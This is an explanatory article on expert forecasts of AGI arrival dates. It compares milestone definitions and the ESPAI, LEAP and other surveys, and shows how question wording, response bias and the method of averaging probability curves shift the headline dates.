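# Expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive: how widely they differ and how far they follow recent progress

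## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and experts differ by decades about when it will exist. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116.

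Forecasters call a prediction of when artificial general intelligence will arrive a "timeline". Comparing two timelines takes care because forecasters often predict different events, and because a single year usually summarizes probabilities spread over many years.

### Thresholds of different heights

"AGI" is too loose a term to forecast with. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, uses it for a range of milestones and makes its forecasts about narrower ones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the coding and also has the taste of the company's best researcher. An AI meets the group's test for a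 SAR if the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, including some that a SAR may be unable to do, such as drafting a contract or planning an advertising campaign. In the 2025 model, a system meets this standard if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs that now exist in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, rather than all of them, using half the country's AI computing power.

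Unlike a definition limited to remote jobs, the survey's two milestones include work such as plumbing and surgery. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could replace surgeons would therefore count even if no hospital bought one. On a plain reading, HLMI is much harder to reach than TED-AI because it includes manual work, requires machines to be cheaper than people, and has no 5% exemption. FAOL should be about as hard as HLMI, since occupations are made of tasks, so a difference in difficulty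 cannot easily explain the 69 years between their dates.

For the other milestones, the choice of milestone can explain much of the gap between forecasts. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median forecast was mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and the start of 2035 for TED-AI. If one person named the first date and another named the second, they might still agree about every detail of the coming decade. Someone who thinks robots will improve slowly could also consistently expect a SAR in 2027 and HLMI in the 2040s.

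The thresholds also cannot all be ranked from easiest to hardest. The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users about a version of AGI with four conditions, one of which involves robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls this definition both too strict and too lenient. Because robotics lags, AI could be able to do office work long before it meets the robotics condition, but a system might also meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

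The dates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting FAOL. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A war or treaty that delayed AI would therefore not prove the HLMI forecast or Lifland and colleagues' forecast wrong.

### From a curve to a single year

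A full timeline is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and the 10%, 25% and 90% points are defined the same way. In December 2025 Lifland put the 10% point for the Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90% point at 2085. The median is therefore five years after the 10% point, while the 90% point is more than fifty years after the median. Most timelines also stretch further after the median than before it, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but obstacles could delay it almost indefinitely.

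For anyone who has to prepare for AGI, the date by which forecasters give it a 25% chance of arriving may matter more than the date by which they give it a 50% chance. 80,000 Hours uses the 25% date to compare groups of forecasters. In February 2026, the Metaculus forecasts averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year comes before the median, and confusing the two can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2028 when it was published in April 2025; 2027 was closer to a most likely year. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for measuring the delay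 from the old most likely year to the new median. Some also mistakenly believed the group had been confident about 2027.

These numbers have two kinds of spread, which are each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Suppose that in 2026 three forecasters answer a question about the same milestone.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
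| Ruth | 2028 | 2032 | 2060 | 75% |
| Piet | 2029 | 2040 | 2085 | 50% |
| Ines | 2031 | 2060 | 2130 | 25% |

The three forecasters' medians are 28 years apart, but their ranges are wide enough that AGI arriving in 2045 would not astonish any of them. Even Ruth, the most certain of the three, has 32 years between her 10% and 90% points.

If the three forecasters kept the same medians but were each certain of the date to within two years, their medians would differ by as much as before, yet at least two of the forecasters would have to be badly wrong. Their probabilities of AGI by 2040 would become 100%, 50% and 0%, which still average 50%.

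That matters for reading surveys, because the headline date usually comes from an average of this sort. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent. Half the respondents supplied years for set probabilities, and half supplied probabilities for set years. The researchers then fitted a smooth, lopsided curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

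$$F(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(y)$$

Here $F_i(y)$ is respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone arrives by year $y$, and the survey's median date is the year in which $F(y)$ reaches 50%. This date can differ from the median of the respondents' individual median dates. A reader needs the individual curves, not just the 2047 date, to tell whether the researchers resemble the first trio or the second. A narrow error band around the average does not show this either. The band narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample rather than to any convergence of opinion.

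### Theory, habit and recent progress

We test the claim that forecast dates follow recent progress in AI more than they follow any stable theory of what intelligence requires. If someone makes a forecast in year *t* and gives a median date of *D*, the median time remaining is *D − t* years.

If a forecaster bases the date on a stable theory, the forecast date *D* stays the same and the years remaining fall by one each year. A forecaster who said 2029 in 2005 says 2029 again in 2015, with 14 years to go instead of 24. If the forecaster always says "twenty years away", *D* moves one year later every year, from 2025 when forecast in 2005 to 2035 when forecast in 2015. If recent progress drives the forecast, *D* may stay the same for a while and then jump after results the forecaster did not expect.

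A few forecasters have kept the same date for more than two decades. According to the AI Futures Project's 2025 review of forecasting methods, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive in 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

An old joke about the field is that AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) checked this against 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. It found no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. It also concluded that experts' dates look like everybody else's, but this was based on an error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether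 a prediction appealed to expert authority, which Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as recording whether the predictor was an expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 36% of all the dates fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 54% for people working on AGI and 27% for AI researchers in general, almost as many of whom put AI more than 75 years away. The dates therefore do cluster, but more loosely than the joke implies. Because most of the predictions were made only once, they cannot show whether anyone's date recedes, which would require asking the same people, or the same kind of people, again.

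Even then, a receding date is weaker evidence of habit than it looks. If the milestone has not arrived by 2029, Piet loses the 10% he had placed before that year. His new median is the year in which his old curve reached 55% (the lost 10% plus half of the remaining 90%), which might be 2042. *D* has moved about two years later, though he has learned only that the milestone hasn't happened yet. At the extreme, a forecaster could consistently hold that arrival has the same chance, about 3.4%, in every year that begins without it, and the median would then always be twenty years away.

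However, waiting can never move *D* earlier, so a move to an earlier date must have some other cause and is more informative. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier three times and then later once. The AI Futures Project lists it as 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. The years remaining fell from 39 to 28, 14 and 6, then rose to 10, so neither the date nor the distance to it stayed fixed.

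The reasons forecasters give suggest that recent progress explains only some of the changes in their forecasts. In 2022 Lifland did cite recent progress, having badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of exam questions across many subjects. The mid-2024 change came at least partly from spending time around people who forecast earlier dates. The July 2025 change came partly from corrections to the group's own model, and that December the group wrote that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

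The reasons forecasters give for a revision can also show how deeply new results influence them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data on the task time horizon, the research organization METR's measure of AI ability. It is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The horizon was doubling faster than the group had thought. Someone with a stable theory could accept that reason, since it only applies an existing rule to new data. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because of the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new model from the AI company Anthropic. That changed the rule itself in response to a new release, which is much harder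 to reconcile with a fixed idea of what the job requires.

Sensitivity to wording is another sign that the dates don't come from a theory. A researcher with a worked-out theory should give roughly the same date however the question is worded. If answers shift by decades when the question is about occupations instead of tasks, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and made one up on the spot. This doesn't show whether their dates come from habit or from recent progress.

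A jump in *D* can also be a sound response to evidence, so forecasters are not necessarily at fault when recent results move their dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A superforecaster who learned of that error would have needed a good reason not to change *D*.

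## How widely researchers disagree when surveyed

Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have differed by decades since the first polls. Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, published an early poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take for a computer to show adult human-level intelligence. Most of them split about evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Readers in 1973 could not have told from the poll which group to believe, and the 20-year forecast had proved wrong by the early 1990s.

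Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to match or outdo an ordinary person in most lines of work, a lower threshold than Grace and colleagues later set for the same term. The median answers put the chance of such a machine at 50% by about 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075.

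The poll also shows how much the result can depend on who replies. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) answered. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 65% answered, and their median date was 2040. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29% answered, and their median date was 2050. The conference-goers were a fifth of the people approached but more than two fifths of those who answered, and the median for the whole pool was also 2040.

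Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Overall, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. People at the one conference specifically about human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question in late 2019 to researchers who publish at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all the tasks people do.

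### The survey of AI authors

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) invites everyone who has recently published at certain venues, so its sample doesn't depend on who attends a meeting. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey. Grace has led four rounds, one in 2016 and one a year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2016, 352 researchers took part (21% of those invited), and in 2022, 738 did (17%). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey.

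For their autumn 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied. They gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short. About 250 people gave dates for each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The average of those 1,714 forecasts gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

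How well this average represents AI researchers in general depends on whether those who did not reply hold similar views. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, put the response rate at 15% and argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a related concern that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both effects would make the published dates too early if people who think powerful AI is far off are less interested in a survey about it.

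Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who replied by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and most groups replied at similar rates. Adding four publication venues to the two they had used in 2022 also made no notable difference to the opinions reported. These results make it unlikely that the 2047 date comes from an unusual mix of institutions or specialties. Grace and colleagues could not rule out bias within each group, because they knew where the non-respondents had published but not what those people thought about AGI.

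A low response rate leaves a lot of room for such a bias. Suppose the 85% who did not reply would have given HLMI only a 30% chance by 2047. The average for everyone invited would then be

$$0.15 \times 50\% + 0.85 \times 30\% = 33\%$$

and the median date would be well after 2047. There is no evidence that the non-respondents were that much more sceptical. But with a rate of 15% the published figure is mostly a fact about the people who chose to answer, and the large sample does nothing to change this.

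### How far individuals stand from the average

Individual researchers' curves lie far from the average curve. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends several changes to how the results are presented, but expresses "very high" confidence in only one, showing the range of responses. It also favours pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. In the pooled data, the middle half of researchers' dates for a 50% chance run from roughly 2045 to some year after 2120. For a 25% chance, they run from about 2030 to about 2100.

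Those ranges are somewhat wider than they would be for HLMI alone, because people who answered about occupations gave much later dates. Even so, a quarter of the respondents thought it would take more than 90 years to reach a 50% chance, and another quarter thought it would take about 20 years or less.

Because the forecasts differ so widely, the method of combining the curves also affects the result. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, but they could have taken the median. If Ruth, Piet and Ines, the three forecasters in the earlier example, give AGI by 2040 chances of 75%, 50% and 25%, both methods give 50%. If Ines then becomes certain that AGI will not come by 2040, the mean drops to 42% and the median stays at 50%. The reanalysis rates the effect of switching to medians on the headline date as high, but rates confidence that the switch would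 be an improvement as very low.

Researchers seem not to realize how far apart their forecasts are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said a moderate amount and 44% said not much. The options are vague, and someone might consider a 20-year gap moderate. Still, if many researchers' dates differ by half a century and few think they disagree much with their colleagues, they probably haven't spent much time comparing their reasons.

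Forecasts also varied by place of study, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Where a researcher went to university can't affect how hard HLMI is to build, so something other than the technical facts must be partly influencing at least one group's answers, perhaps general optimism about technology or a different reading of the question. The effect on the headline date is modest, however. If the share of respondents educated in Asia rose by 20 percentage points, the average date would move roughly two years earlier (about a fifth of 11).

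AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd notes that the respondents still did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, by their median estimate. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

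### A panel that answers every month

ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute has sent monthly questions to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public so that it can compare the three groups. Because it questions the same people repeatedly, it can see whether individuals change their answers. In all, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

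The experts also come from different fields. An economist on the panel may know far more than a conference author about how firms adopt technology, but far less about how to train a model. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. LEAP includes people with a record of forecasting well, to test whether that skill matters.

The eighth wave included a question about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This is a lower bar than HLMI because it excludes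 physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person.

Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. They were therefore forecasting a vote, which might come some years after the system itself if panelists argue about whether it qualifies.

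The median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

It would be a mistake to set 2050 beside the 2047 of ESPAI as if both were dates for a 50% chance. The LEAP date leaves out all the futures in which AGI does not arrive this century, to which the median expert gives 20%. To put them back in, we multiply:

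$$P(\text{AGI by } y) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } y \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date the institute reports. The whole difference comes from the 20% chance of no AGI by 2100.

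The 2057 figure is only an illustration, because multiplying two group medians does not necessarily give the median of the experts' overall forecasts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 80% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 20%, 64% and 25%, so the median is 25%. If the first and third experts swapped their second answers, the median would be 50%. We would need the individual answers to tell whether the real figure is earlier or later than 2057.

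In the same wave, the institute asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. The conversion above puts their chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. Averages and medians can't be compared exactly, but it looks as if some experts think AGI could exist in 2040 without yet having changed the world as much as humans have.

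*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also gives a sense of how the uncertainty divides between doubt in each person's mind and disagreement among people. Across all the questions in its early waves, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports, the two account for about half of the variation each. For a group whose curves are averaged together, the standard way to split the variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

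Here $\mu_i$ is the center of person $i$'s forecast, $\sigma_i$ is how unsure that person is, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the centers. If each person is unsure by 10 years and the centers also vary by 10 years, the total spread is about 14 years. A good part of the range in expert forecasts would therefore remain even if the experts all agreed on a central date. In this example, the spread would shrink only from 14 years to 10.

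Experts still disagree widely on some questions. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Why some groups expect AGI so much sooner

People who work on the dangers of AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the leaders and researchers due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who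 also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

| Survey | When asked | Who answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 AI authors | HLMI | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
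| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two AI conferences | All or almost all human tasks | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 AI authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 AI authors, 1,714 of them on HLMI | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people at a summit | Over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Scientists, industry, policy researchers, economists | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
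| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The usual explanations don't account for the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. The two groups answered within three months of each other, so neither had much more recent progress to go on. The difference in definitions should have narrowed the gap, because the safety leaders' version of AGI includes a good deal of physical work and LEAP's includes none. Several of the safety leaders said this had pushed their dates later, one of them by one to three years. The condition in the LEAP question doesn't explain the gap either, since removing it would widen the gap to about 24 years.

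The safety leaders also agree with each other. The middle half of their 50% dates spans five years, from 2031 to 2036, while the pooled ESPAI range spans more than 75. The latest date any of the 59 gave is 2045, which is earlier than the LEAP experts' median.

Selection must be part of the explanation. Someone who believes that AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, and would be unlikely to be invited to the summit. Readers of the results raised this objection, and one argued that the organizers had invited mainly a single cluster of like-minded people within AI safety and had given them the same influential memos to read. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. But Lifland's revision after spending time around people who forecast earlier dates suggests that attendees could have influenced one another without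 the memos.

The safety leaders may expect AGI earlier because they are better informed. They have thought about the question for years, while a conference author may have thought about it only for the few minutes the survey took. But unusual interest in AGI leads people both to learn more about it and to mix with others who expect it soon, and either could produce early forecasts. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers.

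In a survey of a different group of volunteers, who forecast AI progress in 2025, about half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. This is weak evidence against the idea that people expect AGI soon because they see more clearly where AI is going, since one year is a short test and people who agree about the next year can still disagree about later ones.

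Some people outside AI safety also forecast early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents to a 2026 survey of people who work on national security expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. These respondents are unlikely to have chosen their careers because they believe in AGI. But the people who answer a questionnaire about AI may still be the ones who take it most seriously, and "AGI-like" can be interpreted in many ways.

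Skill at forecasting seems to matter less than which community a person belongs to. LEAP's superforecasters and experts differ by only three years on AGI, but both groups can read the same published forecasts, so their agreement is weaker support for a date near 2050 than it may seem. The institute also asked both groups and the public when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

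The median LEAP expert expects AI to do a full day's programming work reliably by 2030, but expects AGI to take another 20 years. The disagreement with people who expect AGI around 2030 is therefore mostly about what remains to be done after that point. AI might need a few more doublings in the length of task it can manage, or it might need abilities that programming tasks don't measure at all. Having a view on this is close to having a theory of what intelligence requires, but the respondents may not have used one to choose their dates.

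A single survey doesn't show how researchers arrived at their dates. Suppose Piet gives 2040 as his median. He may have estimated how much computation a brain does and worked out when a computer of that power will be affordable. He may have extrapolated from the last three years of test results. Or he may just feel that AGI is about 15 years off, and may have said much the same in 2016. The survey records 2040 in every case. The wide spread of dates shows that researchers don't share a theory, but each of them could still firmly hold a different one.

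LEAP provides more evidence of forecasters' reasons, because its panelists explain their forecasts in writing. By late 2025, the institute had 1.7 million words of these explanations to analyze. But people are sometimes wrong about why they believe something, and an explanation written after choosing a date may justify the date without showing how the panelist arrived at it. A better test is to change one thing, such as the wording of the question, and see whether the date changes.

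## How the wording of the question changes the date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI tests how the wording of a question affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of a question to random groups of respondents, so the groups should have held much the same opinions beforehand. If their answers differ by decades, the difference comes from the wording.

### Every task, or every occupation

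In 2023, the 774 respondents who answered the question about occupations, called full automation of labor (FAOL), gave it a 50% chance by 2116. Other respondents answered a question about tasks, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and gave it a 50% chance by 2047, 69 years earlier. The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in 2016 and 2022.

The gap is hard to derive from one coherent view. Since occupations are made of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. For any year $y$,

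$$P(\text{FAOL by } y) \geq P(\text{HLMI by } y)$$

The survey found the reverse. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts puts the 20% point for full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2051. Researchers therefore collectively give machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but less than a 20% chance of being able to do every occupation by then. This is odder because FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

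One explanation is that only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science. But the disruption would have to be very likely. Suppose people who dated FAOL agreed with the HLMI group about everything else, and thought that a disruption, with probability $q$, would rule out full automation by 2047. Their forecast for that year would be

$$(1-q) \times 50\%$$

which is below 20% only if $q$ is above 60%. AI researchers would have to think it more likely than not that a war or some other disaster will derail their field within 24 years. Some may, but it is a strange thing for the whole group to believe.

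The questions that came before it are a more likely explanation. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and date that too. So they had already given a year for one of the hardest jobs they could think of, and FAOL can't come before it. The HLMI group was asked about "every task" without these steps, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, 2116 is a more considered answer than the much better known 2047. But thinking about hard cases can also make people overestimate obstacles, so the extra steps don't guarantee a better forecast.

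Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". An earlier version of the paper by Grace and colleagues suggests this, in a passage that Bouchard (2025) quotes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Others may have given the year when they expected employers to actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The first misreading would mean that many respondents were not inconsistent, and that the 2047 date is for something closer to AGI than to HLMI as the survey defined it.

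Respondents may also see a job as more than its tasks, because someone has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan has failed. Those seem to be tasks too if "every task" is read literally, but few people read a survey that literally. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Asking half the respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question would at least show how much of the gap comes from these lead-in questions.

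### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's other experiment varies the form of the answer while keeping the event the same. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years framing). Each person kept the same framing throughout.

The half of the sample asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while the half asked for probabilities didn't reach 50% for 34 years, until 2057. Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would give matching answers to both kinds of question. The published date of 2047 combines the two halves' forecasts and matches neither.

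The effect is visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. These are the median responses that AI Impacts reports:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
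| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

(The last two rows differ because of a slip in the 2016 questionnaire, which later rounds kept so that their results would stay comparable.)

The table also allows a rough comparison of the two wording effects. For HLMI, asking for a probability instead of a year moves the 50% point from 20 years to 40. Among people who gave years, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it from 20 years to 70.

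The same thing happens with forecasts for a single, familiar job. Among respondents asked for the year by which there was an even chance of automating retail sales, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the probability that it would happen by 2043, the median was 50%, so about half thought the chance was no better than even. It is unclear why asking for a year produces earlier dates. Perhaps people asked for a year imagine the automation going ahead and estimate how long it will take, while people asked for a probability first consider whether it will happen at all.

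### How three answers become one date

Nobody can average years with probabilities directly, which is why Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers before combining them. On such a curve, the probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

The number $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, by making this sum as small as possible:

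$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2$$

A respondent who gives the median answers from the table puts the probability of arrival at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$ years approximates these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. If a second respondent doubles each number of years and a third multiplies each by ten, their curves have the same shape but are stretched by those factors. Forty years after the survey, the three curves give probabilities of 81%, 50% and 8%, with a mean of 46%.

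| Curve | Years until 50% | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 20 | 39 |
| Second respondent | 40 | 78 |
| Third respondent | 200 | 392 |
| Mean of the three probabilities | 45 | 166 |
| Median of the three probabilities | 40 | 78 |

Using the mean instead of the median changes the 50% date by five years and the 80% date by 88 years. The one sceptic hardly affects the middle of the mean curve but determines its upper end, because the mean cannot get far above two thirds until the sceptic's curve starts to rise.

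Some respondents in the real survey were even more sceptical and answered "never", which the researchers recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. If a fifth of a group answers "never", the group's mean probability cannot exceed 80% on any date that matters. Something like this must explain why the 80% point for FAOL falls in the year 2843 under the original method. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless, because the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

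Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, because an ordinary mean barely changes when one forecast falls from 1% to 0.1%. Adamczewski's reanalysis could not use this method because, in nearly every year, many of the fitted curves give values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such value can pull the whole average to the same extreme.

The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, even though the gamma curves fit more than 15% of responses extremely poorly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%.

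What does move it is the decision about which answers to combine, and how. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, took medians and used the flexible curves:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

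(The 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.) The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073, although no respondent changed an answer. The pooled 80% date is a little earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though the much later FAOL answers now carry half the weight. This is because using medians prevents the most sceptical respondents from pushing the 80% date much later.

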